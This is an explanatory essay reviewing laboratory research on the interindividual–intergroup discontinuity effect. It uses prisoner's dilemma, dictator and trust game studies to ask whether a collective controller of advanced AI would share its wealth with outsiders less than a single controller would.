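# Do Groups Share Less than Individuals? Collective Control of Advanced AI and Generosity to Outsiders

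## What would it mean for a group to be less generous than a person?

Advanced AI could produce more wealth than any company or country controls today, and whoever controlled it would decide how much of that wealth reached everyone else. Control might fall to one person who decides alone (a single controller) or to several people or states that must decide together (a collective controller). Either way, most of humanity would be outsiders, with no vote or share in the body that decides. Suppose the AI yields 100 units of wealth a year. One person might give away 10 of them, while a committee of nine might give away 30, or only 2.

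A collective controller could take at least three forms. A company board is a small group of directors who vote on what the firm does with its AI and who answer to shareholders or are bound by a founding charter. A ruling party controls a state without serious rivals, and its leading committees decide how the AI is used. In a coalition of states, several governments run the AI under a common agreement, each with its own delegation and often a veto.

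Nobody has observed any of these bodies, or a single person, sharing out the proceeds of such a system. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games played for money. Since the 1980s, the social psychologists Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues have compared groups with individuals in such games and found that groups facing groups tend to compete more, or cooperate less, than individuals facing individuals. They called this the interindividual–intergroup discontinuity effect, or discontinuity effect for short. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues) reviewed 130 such comparisons and found that groups were generally more competitive.

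Competing with someone and declining to share with them are different acts, and psychologists and economists study them with different games. Evidence that groups compete more than individuals therefore doesn't by itself show that the committee of nine would share less.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on the discontinuity effect use the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

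In the laboratory, money takes the place of prison. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to compete, and the simplest payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| | The other side cooperates | The other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you get 1, they get 4 |
| **You compete** | you get 4, they get 1 | 2 each |

A player who cares only about their own payoff gets one more by competing, whatever the other side does. If the other side cooperates, competing brings 4 and cooperating brings 3, and if the other side competes, competing brings 2 and cooperating brings 1. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. But if both sides reason this way, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. This is a mixed-motive game, in which each side can gain from cooperating with the other and also from exploiting it.

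Two cooperators earn 6 between them, an exploiter and a victim earn 5, and two competitors earn 4. Researchers also require mutual cooperation to give the highest total, because otherwise the players could do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other, and a competitive choice would no longer be a sign of competition.

In *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals?*, Takemura and Yuki used these proportions with real money at Hokkaido University. In one of their payoff tables, a group that exploited the other earned 492 yen and the exploited group earned 123 yen. Two cooperating groups earned 369 yen each (about three US dollars at the time), and two competing groups earned 246 yen each. Each group had three members, and the lone players faced the same table divided by three, so each person had the same amount at stake in both conditions. Before each of ten rounds,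 the lone players met face to face for 15 seconds, while each group sent one representative to meet the other's. Nothing they said was binding. The groups then had 20 seconds to agree on a choice.

This standard design differs from the AI case in two ways that matter. First, groups play groups and individuals play individuals, so both sides change at once, whereas in the AI case only the controller changes and the outsiders stay the same. Second, the prize grows with the size of the group. A real controller would have one fixed stream of wealth, and a larger body would have to split whatever it keeps among more people.

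### How severe is the conflict?

Not all prisoner's dilemmas are equally hard to cooperate in. Rapoport (1967), in *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, took up a one-number summary that researchers now call the K-index, or K:

K = (mutual cooperation payoff − mutual competition payoff) ÷ (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

For the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, K is (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.33. The yen payoffs give the same figure, 123 ÷ 369, because multiplying every payoff by the same number or adding the same fee to each does not change K.

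K always lies between 0 and 1. When it is low, the two sides' interests conflict severely because exploiting a cooperator brings a large gain and mutual competition leaves both sides only slightly worse off than mutual cooperation. In mild conflict, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues write in *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, there is little to gain from exploitation and much to lose if both sides compete.

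K measures only one of the three steps between the lowest payoff and the highest. The first step goes from being exploited to mutual competition, the second from there to mutual cooperation, and the third from there to exploiting a cooperator. K is the second step as a share of the whole distance. Experimenters call the first step's share fear, because it is what a cooperator loses if the other side competes, and the third step's share greed, because it is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. The three shares add up to 1.

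| Payoffs, highest to lowest | Greed | K | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10, 9, 6, 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 50, 1, −1, −50 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The three games in the middle have the same K but give players quite different reasons to compete. With payoffs of 10, 9, 6 and 1, a player gains only one extra unit by exploiting a cooperator but loses five by cooperating with a competitor, so someone who competes is probably protecting themselves. With 10, 6, 3 and 1, the stronger incentive is the four extra units a player can gain by exploiting a cooperator.

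The bottom row comes from a real experiment. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah compared seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* reports that cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% depending on the payoffs. Cooperation was lowest in the game with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites a later study in which cooperation also rose with K, though its players learned the result of each game before the next, which may have affected their choices. The 2024 paper's own three experiments had 1,993 participants and used games that each pair played only once. Their most robust finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more relative to mutual competition, which is the comparison in the numerator of K. The paper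 also warns against relying on K alone, since several studies have found different rates of cooperation in games with the same K.

So K roughly indicates how severe the conflict of interest in a game is. This matters because Wildschut and Pinter's review found that the gap between groups and individuals widens as the conflict becomes more severe. One experiment may therefore find a larger gap than another only because its payoffs were different.

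### Dictator, ultimatum and trust games

A competitive choice in the prisoner's dilemma is a poor measure of generosity, because a player can make it for defensive reasons. Takemura and Yuki's lone players competed in 26% of rounds, against an average of 15% in earlier American studies, and the researchers attributed the difference to Japanese players' distrust of strangers rather than to greed. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, asked participants to rate twenty possible reasons for their choice, including distrust of the other person and the wish to earn more than the other person. Researchers have also tried to separate such motives with three other games that have different rules.

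In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player. Because the second player can't reward or punish the giver, the gift is the closest laboratory measure of generosity, though givers may also want to look good to the experimenter.

The ultimatum game starts in the same way, but the second player can accept or refuse the offer, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. The offer therefore reflects both generosity and caution, since the second player may refuse a low offer. Refusals measure how much people will give up to avoid accepting a split they find unfair.

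In the trust game, the first player can send some money to the second. The experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, before the second player receives it and decides how much to send back. The amount sent mainly measures trust, but also some generosity and willingness to take risks. The amount returned measures whether people repay trust when nothing forces them to.

Someone who behaves well in one of these games may not behave well in the others. Haesevoets and colleagues report that in their earlier study of seven games, which included these three and the prisoner's dilemma, people's choices correlated at only 0.22 on average. A person's choice in one game therefore typically accounts for about 5% of the variation in another (0.22 squared). Some pairs of games showed no significant correlation. These figures are for individuals, but they are a good reason not to use a group's record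 in the prisoner's dilemma to predict how much it would give away.

### Rivals and powerless outsiders

The games correspond to two situations that an AI controller could face. In one, the outsider is a rival who can strike back, as when two companies or two states race to build advanced AI. Each could keep an agreement to slow down or share the proceeds, but each would gain by breaking it while the other complied, and both would lose if both broke it. The prisoner's dilemma fits this case fairly well, and *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (Fischer and Savranevski, 2023) describes the game as a primary model for the study of war and conflict.

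The fit depends on what happens when both sides compete. If an all-out race would ruin both, competing against a rival who also competes is worse for each side than giving way, and the game is Chicken. Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, found that groups were no more competitive than individuals in a Chicken game where mutual competition had a very low payoff. The rivals' beliefs about how dangerous the race is could therefore matter as much as whether a group or a person is in charge.

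In the other situation the outsider is powerless. Once a controller has secure control, meaning control that outsiders can neither threaten nor take away, it doesn't have to bargain with anyone. It chooses how much of its wealth to give, as in the dictator game. The match is imperfect here too, because the amounts are so different. A dictator in the laboratory divides perhaps ten dollars, and giving away half is a real sacrifice relative to the prize. A controller with a very large fortune could transform outsiders' lives with a fraction it would hardly miss, so a modest gift in the laboratory might understate what the same motives would lead to at that scale.

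Real outsiders could also fall somewhere between these cases. A country whose factories supply the controller's chips can refuse to sell them, which puts it closer to the responder in an ultimatum game. The shift from one situation to the other closely resembles a trust game. Investors, voters or allied states might back a developer early, while it still needs them, in return for a promise to share later. Once the AI works and control is secure, the developer is like the second player, who holds the multiplied money and decides how much to send back.

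There is an argument that the discontinuity effect should not carry over from rivals to powerless outsiders. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart describe it in terms of zero-sum situations, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No choice is then good for both sides, whether they are groups or individuals, so there is no reason to expect groups to behave differently. Splitting a fixed sum with a powerless outsider is zero-sum in this sense. But Wildschut, van Horen and Hart also cite a zero-sum negotiation experiment in which the effect did appear. That is some evidence against the argument, though not much about powerless outsiders, since a recipient in the dictator game, unlike a negotiator, cannot hold out for better terms.

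How generous a group would be depends largely on why groups compete. If they compete mainly from fear of the other side, a group with secure control has nothing left to fear and might share as readily as one person would. But Wildschut and his co-authors also argue that people follow norms of fairness and reciprocity when dealing with each other as individuals, and a norm of loyalty to their own side, at outsiders' expense, when dealing with each other as groups. Such a norm does not depend on outsiders being dangerous, so it could lead a board, a party or a coalition to keep more for its own members long after the race was over.

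## How much more competitively do groups play than individuals?

Most early estimates of the gap come from one laboratory procedure, which Insko, Schopler and their colleagues used repeatedly with small changes. The details matter because the size of the gap depends on how the experimenter sets up the game. Takemura and Yuki copied the 1990 version at Hokkaido University and described it step by step.

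### What a participant goes through

A student volunteer gets a numbered card to use in place of her name and draws a slip that assigns her to a room. In the individual version, she sits alone and her opponent sits in another room. In the group version, she sits with two other students, and their three opponents sit in another room.

The experimenter explains the payoff table, gives her a short quiz on it and plays one practice round with her. The two choices go by the letters X and Y. The experimenter never uses the words "competition" or "cooperation" and never calls the groups teams, since words like these could hint at how people ought to play. Then the paid rounds begin, and each has the same four steps:

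1. The students turn over a new payoff table and have 20 seconds to think about it. Members of a group can talk it over with each other.
2. The two sides meet at a table outside the rooms for their 15 seconds of talk, and nobody may leave early. A group can change its representative at any time.
3. Everyone goes back to their room, and each side writes down its choice within 20 seconds. A group must reach a consensus, and in Hokkaido every group did.
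4. The experimenter collects the choices, works out the earnings and tells both sides the result.

The experiment ends after ten rounds, but the students had expected more, so nobody could wait until the last round to break a promise. The amounts in the payoff table change from round to round, but their proportions stay the same. Each person has as much at stake in a group as alone.

Groups in these experiments have only 40 seconds of private discussion per round, while a company board might spend weeks on one decision. Nobody can tell from the results whether the extra time would make a board more or less competitive.

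### Japan and the United States

Takemura and Yuki ran 26 sessions with individuals and 18 with groups, using 160 students, 134 of them men. They treated each session as one observation because the players in a session react to each other. Groups made the competitive choice 50% of the time, compared with 26% for individuals, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Groups competed more in all ten rounds, and the gap showed no clear trend across rounds.

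Sessions varied a lot, though. The standard deviation, a measure of how far sessions typically lie from their average, was 26 percentage points for individuals and 27 for groups. The 24-point gap is therefore about 0.9 standard deviations. Psychologists would call that large, but the two kinds of session still overlap considerably.

The researchers set their results beside those of the 1990 American experiment that they had copied, and beside eleven other comparisons from six papers by Insko and his colleagues:

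| | Individuals competing | Groups competing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese replication | 26% | 50% | 24 |
| American experiment of 1990 | 5% | 51% | 46 |
| Eleven other American comparisons, average | 15% | 51% | 35 |
| Eleven other American comparisons, range | 4% to 29% | 28% to 75% | 19 to 47 |

The Japanese groups competed almost exactly as often as the average American group, but the lone Japanese players competed more than the lone American players, so the gap between groups and individuals was smaller in Japan. Only three of the twelve American comparisons had a smaller gap than the Japanese one. This surprised cross-cultural psychologists, who had long described Japan as a collectivist society, in which people favour their own group and distrust outsiders. That view implies a larger gap in Japan than in the United States.

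So the size of the gap depends on how individuals behave as well as how groups do. Likewise, whether a board controlling advanced AI would share less than a single ruler would depend partly on the ruler, and a distrustful ruler might share no more than the board.

The effect also appears outside this set-up. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) lists earlier studies that found it in people's diaries of their daily lives, among Dutch participants, and in a task where groups traded folded paper figures that they could exchange for money. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Insko and Schopler, 1994) found that the gap between groups and individuals was as large with three sides playing as with two. This is relevant to AI because a race to build it could easily have more than two sides.

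### What makes the gap larger

Researchers who want to combine many experiments use a meta-analysis, in which they put all the results on a common scale and look for features that go with larger or smaller effects. The 2003 review by Wildschut and colleagues was a meta-analysis of 48 experiments, and it identified four conditions that enlarge the gap:

- **A free or always cooperative opponent.** In some experiments the other side is a script. The gap was larger when the opponent chose freely, or when the script always cooperated, than when the script was reciprocal and answered competition with competition.
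- **A joint decision.** The gap was larger when the members of a group made one decision together than when each member decided alone.
- **Free conversation between the sides.** The gap was larger when the two sides could talk to each other without restrictions.
- **A severe conflict of interest.** The gap was larger in games with a low K.

Each of the four was associated with the size of the gap after accounting for the other three. However, these associations come from comparisons between experiments, and experiments that allowed conversation may also have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways.

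Conversation probably widens the gap because it helps individuals cooperate much more than it helps groups. Wildschut and his co-authors attribute the gap to greater fear and greed between groups, which would make a group less likely than an individual to believe the other side's promises and more likely to break its own.

The finding about opponents matters most for outsiders who can't retaliate. A reciprocal opponent punishes competition in the next round, but a script that always cooperates never does. If groups competed only to protect themselves, the gap between groups and individuals should be small against such a script, yet the meta-analysis finds that this is one of the cases where the gap is larger. This is a reason to doubt that secure control would remove a group's extra competitiveness, although a partner in a prisoner's dilemma still makes a choice in every round, unlike a powerless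 outsider.

The standard experiment meets at least three of the four conditions, since the opponents choose freely, the group decides together and the two sides talk. The average gap of 35 points in the American studies is therefore probably near the upper end for groups in general. Any collective controller would by definition make joint decisions, but the other conditions would vary by case.

### Does a larger group compete more?

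Groups in the standard experiment have three members, but a board might have nine and a coalition's council might have thirty. If competitiveness rose steadily with group size, large bodies would be far worse partners than we would expect from the laboratory groups.

McGlynn and Harding (2009), in *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions*, had 487 students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either one against one or one against a group of two to eight. Two individuals cooperated more with each other than an individual and a group did, but the researchers found no effect of group size. They concluded that the drop in cooperation happens all at once, between one person and two. Individuals distrusted the groups before the first round, and the groups distrusted the individuals too.

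Taken at face value, this means that replacing one ruler with two matters more than enlarging a committee from two to eight. But the experiment had only 487 students, enough for about eleven sessions of each of the eight kinds of pairing if they were spread evenly, so it could have missed a modest effect of group size. Bodies with dozens or hundreds of members also work differently from a group of eight students who can all talk to each other, because most members leave the discussion to a few.

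### Acting as a group and facing one

The standard experiment compares groups playing groups with individuals playing individuals, so it can't show whether people compete more because they belong to a group or because they face one. A board that bargains with another company or a government is a group facing another group, but a board that decides what to give to billions of unorganised people is not.

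*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) separated the two causes. Every participant belonged to a set of three people and believed they were playing against another set of three. A set acted as a group if a majority vote bound its members, and as individuals if there was no such vote. This gave four conditions: a group against a group, a group against individuals, individuals against a group, and individuals against individuals.

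Participants competed less when neither side voted than in the other three conditions taken together. They competed most when both sides voted, significantly more than when only one side did. The two conditions in which only one side voted did not differ significantly, so acting as a group and facing one seemed to matter about equally.

If the two influences are equal and simply add up, a group facing individuals would show about half the gap between groups and individuals found in the standard experiment. For the American studies, that would be about 17 points instead of 35. This is a rough guess, and the experiment supports it less than it may seem to. For a controller facing unorganised outsiders, the most important comparison is between groups playing individuals and individuals playing individuals, and none of the three comparisons makes it directly. The first comes closest, but it includes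 the condition in which both sides voted, which was the most competitive and could account for much of the difference.

McGlynn and Harding found less cooperation when a group played an individual than when two individuals played each other. But this result describes the interaction as a whole, so the additional competition may have come as much from individuals who distrusted the groups as from the groups themselves. The laboratory evidence therefore still favours a board being more competitive than a single controller when both deal with individuals, but the gap is smaller and less certain than before.

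### How far can the finding be trusted?

The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Insko and his colleagues produced all twelve of the American comparisons in the table, and he also co-wrote both the 2003 meta-analysis and the 2025 experiment on power. Even Takemura and Yuki thanked him for advice on planning their replication. A single team tends to reuse the same procedure, so any quirk in it will affect many studies, though none of this suggests that the results are wrong.

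Evidence from outside this group of researchers is mixed. McGlynn and Harding got a result in the same direction, but economists, who have mostly studied teams of two, often got a different one. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams and individuals play a series of games, each with a fixed number of rounds. The teams started out significantly less cooperative than the individuals, as the psychologists would have predicted, but soon became more cooperative. Teammates worked out in their discussions that cooperation paid better and that their opponents would probably see this too, though they fully expected a betrayal near the end.

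*Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel) found that teams also learned to cooperate faster than individuals, and cooperated more stably, when the game had no fixed end. *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero) studied a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. Teams sustained cooperation better than individuals when players could punish each other. *Is there no "I" in "Team"?* (Waichman and von Blanckenburg, 2020) found no detectable difference between teams and individuals in a standard Cournot duopoly, a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises.

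One of these results conflicts more directly with the 2003 meta-analysis. In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, and both teams and individuals cooperated 95% to 100% of the time in the first stage. According to the meta-analysis, free conversation should have widened the gap between teams and individuals, but here it apparently closed it.

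Experience may explain these differences. Kagel and McGee's teams played a series of whole games and could learn from each, while the psychologists' groups usually played a single game of ten rounds or fewer, and in Hokkaido ten rounds were not enough for the gap to close. Team size probably doesn't explain the differences, since pairs behaved like larger groups in McGlynn and Harding's experiment. If experience is the explanation, the discontinuity effect mainly describes groups that are new to the situation. A body that had just gained control of advanced AI would be new to its situation, and it might settle the most important questions before it had learned anything from experience.

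Publication bias is another reason to doubt the size of the effect. If researchers and journals tended not to publish experiments in which groups and individuals behaved alike, the published gaps would be too large on average, and so would meta-analytic estimates based on them. Small experiments make this worse, because only a large gap reaches statistical significance when there are few sessions. The older work is also hard to check. Takemura and Yuki couldn't test statistically whether the Japanese gap differed from the American one, because most of the published papers gave neither standard deviations nor effect sizes.

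Wildschut and Insko's 2025 experiment is the best recent check on the size of the gap between groups and individuals. It had 398 participants, more than all but one of the 48 experiments in the meta-analysis. The participants, students at the University of Southampton, each made a single choice, with no conversation. Those in the group condition were told that their group of about ten would decide by majority vote, but they never met the other members, and the experimenter didn't count the votes. Groups competed 74% of the time and individuals 63%. This 11-point gap is less than a third of the earlier American average and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

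The gap varied between versions of the game. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, 69% of participants in the group condition competed, compared with 43% of individuals, a gap of 26 points. In the four versions where one side had more power than the other, the average gap was about 7 points. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions but acknowledged that they might have missed a small one. The study included no conversation between the sides or discussion within the group. The meta-analysis associates conversation between the sides with a larger gap, so the smaller result here doesn't show that the older studies' estimates were too high.

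The experiment was not a preregistered replication either. Researchers who preregister publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which prevents them from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want. Wildschut and Insko ran their experiment before preregistration became common in social psychology, though they have since made their data and code public. There doesn't seem to be any preregistered replication of the discontinuity effect, which is a gap in the evidence for a four-decade-old finding.

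Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students. The effect has appeared in a sample of mostly men in Hokkaido and in samples of mostly or only women in Southampton, so the balance of men and women probably doesn't explain it. But few undergraduates have sat on a board or negotiated for a government, and people who have may be better at reaching agreements, or more used to putting their own side first.

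The stakes were also tiny. In Hokkaido, two lone players would each have earned about 1,080 yen by cooperating in all ten rounds and about 720 yen by always competing, a difference of less than three US dollars at the time. In the 2015 experiment on accountability, Wildschut and colleagues told students that they would keep what they earned, then paid everyone £1 regardless of their choices. With so little money at stake, some students may treat the game as a contest to win, and others may cooperate because being kind costs them almost nothing. Larger stakes could therefore make the gap wider or narrower.

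## Why do groups compete more?

Psychologists and economists have offered five main explanations for why groups compete more than individuals. These explanations lead to different predictions about what a group would do once it had secure control. Fear of the other side would no longer matter, but members could still encourage each other to be selfish.

### Five explanations

The fear explanation is that groups compete to protect themselves. According to *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012), groups, unlike individuals, expect their opponents to be greedy. Two individuals may trust each other, but a group expects another group to exploit any cooperation, so it competes. If this is right, groups should compete less when they have a safer way to protect themselves, and people should be more guarded with a group than with a person.

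According to the greed explanation, group members help each other justify exploiting outsiders. Someone on her own has to justify exploiting a cooperative stranger to herself, but in a group, one member suggests it, another agrees, and it soon seems reasonable. If this is right, groups should exploit opponents they expect to cooperate, even when they could choose a safe alternative.

A third possibility is that groups give their members anonymity. A lone player assumes that the other side will know who made a selfish choice, but when a group makes that choice, outsiders cannot tell which members wanted it. If this explanation is right, groups should compete less when outsiders can see how each member voted. A committee that votes in secret gives its members an anonymity that a single ruler never has.

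Members may also feel that they owe it to their own side to get the best result for it. Wildschut and his co-authors contrast this norm of loyalty with the norms of fairness between individuals, and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a similar distinction between individual and group morality in 1941. Unlike greed, this norm can make generous people act selfishly. A director might give away much of her own money and still think it wrong to vote for giving away the company's. The norm should affect people even when they decide alone, if they have a group in mind. Kugler and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more competitive when the researchers made their group membership more salient. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who had to answer to their group competed more than individuals did.

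Finally, groups may understand the game better. Three people talking over the prisoner's dilemma are more likely than one person to notice that competing earns more whatever the other side does. If so, groups should choose better than individuals in any game that takes some thought, including games in which the best choice is to cooperate. A group whose members never talk should have no advantage. This explanation gives no reason to expect groups to be meaner to powerless outsiders, since deciding how much to give them doesn't require solving a puzzle.

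These explanations are compatible, and most of the experiments were designed to test whether one of them contributes to the gap, not whether it explains all of it.

### Separating fear from greed

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the same choice protects a player and exploits the opponent, so it says little about the player's motive. Insko and his colleagues dealt with this by adding a third option, which was to withdraw. If either side withdraws, both get a safe, middling payoff. Here is what you would earn with the payoffs from earlier (4, 3, 2 and 1) if withdrawal paid 2.5:

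| | They cooperate | They withdraw | They compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **You withdraw** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **You compete** | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

Competing is no longer the best protection, because if you're sure the other side will compete, you get 2.5 by withdrawing and only 2 by competing. Competing is the best choice only if there is a reasonable chance that the other side will cooperate and you can take advantage of it.

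If the other side competes with probability p and otherwise cooperates, competing earns you 4 − 2p on average, cooperating earns 3 − 2p, and withdrawing always earns 2.5. A player willing to exploit others therefore does best by competing when p is below 0.75 and withdrawing when it is above. A player who would never exploit anyone does best by cooperating when p is below 0.25 and withdrawing when it is above. Fear that the other side will compete pushes both kinds of player towards withdrawal, so the players who still compete are mostly hoping to gain.

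The separation isn't perfect. A greedy player who is almost certain the other side will compete also withdraws, so some withdrawals come from greedy players. Someone may also compete to finish ahead of the other side, not for the extra money.

Insko, Schopler and colleagues used this kind of option in their 1990 study, which Takemura and Yuki later took as their model. Groups still competed more than individuals when they could withdraw instead. Fear alone can't explain that, and the researchers concluded that both fear and greed contributed to the gap.

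Kugler and colleagues describe another way to separate fear from greed, from an unpublished experiment that Kugler ran with Garza and Becker. It compared the prisoner's dilemma with two related games. In Chicken, a frightened player gives way, so only a player who hopes to exploit the other competes. In the Stag Hunt, both sides do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. Nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, so the only reason to compete is fear. Groups competed more than individuals in both games, by a similar amount, and the gap was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. We would expect this pattern if fear and greed each contributed to the gap, although the result never went through journal review as far as Kugler and colleagues report.

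### What happens when a group expects cooperation?

The payoff table suggests that a group may not become friendlier as it comes to trust the other side. Suppose a player's estimate of p falls from 0.8 to 0.1. At 0.8, both kinds of player withdraw. At 0.1, they no longer have a reason to withdraw, so the player who refuses to exploit others cooperates and the player who is willing to exploit them competes.

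Insko, Kirchner and colleagues tested this in two experiments with a three-choice game, reported in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization* (2005). The first varied how trustworthy the opponent appeared. Groups and individuals both cooperated more with a trustworthy opponent, but the opponent's trustworthiness did not significantly change how much either competed. The researchers suggested that competing against a trustworthy opponent may have seemed too unfair.

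The second experiment varied whether the opponent belonged to the same category as the participants. Groups and individuals again cooperated more with opponents of their own category, but only groups also competed more with them. Since the only other choice was to withdraw, groups must have withdrawn less. So when the other side seemed more like them, some groups stopped protecting themselves and cooperated, while others tried to exploit it.

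In the second experiment, removing some of the fear made some groups more exploitative, but not individuals. This is some of the best evidence that fear doesn't fully explain why groups compete more. It bears directly on secure control, because a controller that outsiders can't threaten has even less to fear than a group that expects its opponent to cooperate. However, only one of the two experiments found this effect, and the participants still faced an opponent who could hurt them.

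### Listening to what groups talk about

Players' conversations, like their choices, are evidence about their motives. In their 1994 experiments, Insko and Schopler found that statements of fear and statements of greed were both more frequent in discussions between groups than in discussions between individuals. *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 1995) found the same for statements of distrust and greed.

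Counts like these show that both motives come up more often when groups meet, but not that the motives cause the choices. People often say what sounds acceptable, and "we can't trust them" is a more respectable reason to compete than "we could take their money". A group that had already decided to compete might talk about distrust to excuse it.

Kugler and colleagues report two trust-game studies in which groups said they expected the other side to return less than individuals expected, which fits the idea that groups are more suspicious. The evidence that people distrust groups as such is weaker. The 2007 experiment that separated acting as a group from facing one found that both mattered, but in one of the trust-game studies, players sent about as much money to groups as to individuals. In a separate study of the prisoner's dilemma, players didn't seem to care which kind of opponent they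 had. Perhaps being in a group makes people suspicious of whoever is on the other side. If so, a board might distrust even unorganised outsiders who posed no threat to it.

### Do members hide behind the group?

Schopler and colleagues ran their 1995 experiment mainly to test the anonymity explanation. Groups played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the withdrawal option, and members voted on what to choose. Some members expected the other group to learn how each of them had voted, while others expected their votes to stay private. Those who expected to be identified made fewer competitive choices and more cooperative ones.

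Anonymity therefore explains at least part of the gap, but it is less clear how. Members whose votes would become known may have felt ashamed to exploit people who could identify them, worried about an angry reaction, or expected the other side to behave better in return. Schopler and colleagues discussed several interpretations and didn't settle on one. Shame could still restrain a board with secure control, but worry about the other side's reaction probably wouldn't.

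*Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of having cover from the effect of discussion in a study of 795 university students in Slovakia. In one condition, three anonymous people each made a private choice, and the experimenters picked one at random as the group's decision without saying whose it was. Everyone had cover, but there was no discussion. In another condition, three people had to discuss and agree on a joint choice. Both arrangements reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. So cover can make people less cooperative without any discussion, and discussion can do so when the members know each other's views.

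### Do groups just reason better?

Many economists read the evidence differently. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after reviewing 25 years of experiments. On this view, groups compete more in a one-off prisoner's dilemma because they are better at working out that competing earns them more whatever the other side does.

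The strongest support for this comes from games that test reasoning and have little to do with kindness. In the beauty-contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If everyone realises this, the best choice is about 22, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0. Groups and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but groups moved towards 0 faster in later rounds and earned more than individuals when the two played each other. Groups also played more strategically than individuals in a signalling game, in which one player's choices reveal information to another, and were better at applying what they had learned when the payoffs changed.

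Other games test reasoning and selfishness at once. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass, and the total prize grows with each pass. The player who stops gets the larger share, so each is tempted to stop just before the other does. Groups stopped significantly earlier than individuals. In a version where the total prize stayed the same, groups were both less altruistic and less prone to reasoning errors.

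Kugler and colleagues describe an ultimatum-game experiment in which groups made lower offers than individuals. Members who then played again on their own kept their offers low. If they had been selfish only because others backed them up or because the group hid them, they should have become more generous once they were alone. They seem more likely to have learned something in the group, either about the game or about how little the other side would accept, though the group may also have made them care less about the other side.

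One problem with treating better reasoning as the main cause, however, is that "rational" in this literature, as in standard game theory, means both reasoning well and caring only about one's own payoff. Good reasoning helps a group get what it wants, but a group that wanted to be fair could use it to be fair more effectively. Kugler and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that groups differ from individuals in their preferences as well as in how well they understand the game. Part of the economists' case is therefore the same as the greed explanation.

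The timing doesn't fit this account well either. In the beauty-contest game, groups did better only after they had seen some results, but in Hokkaido, groups competed more than individuals from the first round. Wildschut and Insko's 2025 experiment also fits poorly, because it found a gap between groups and individuals without any group discussion. That gap was much smaller than in the older studies, though, so discussion may have caused part of the gap in those studies.

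Groups also make some decisions worse than individuals do. In several auction experiments, they were more likely to overbid, sometimes paying more for a prize than it was worth. Kugler and colleagues suggest that groups may become less rational than individuals in highly competitive settings, which would presumably include a race to build advanced AI.

In 2007, Insko and a co-author reviewed the evidence and judged that explanations based on fear and greed fitted it better than those based on discussion and understanding. They added that nobody yet had a complete explanation. Insko was partly judging his own theory, and the two economists' reviews, which cover a much wider range of games, came out five years later. Still, the findings about withdrawal are hard to explain by reasoning alone, and so are those about revealed votes, since knowing that the other group will see your vote doesn't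 make you worse at working out the payoffs.

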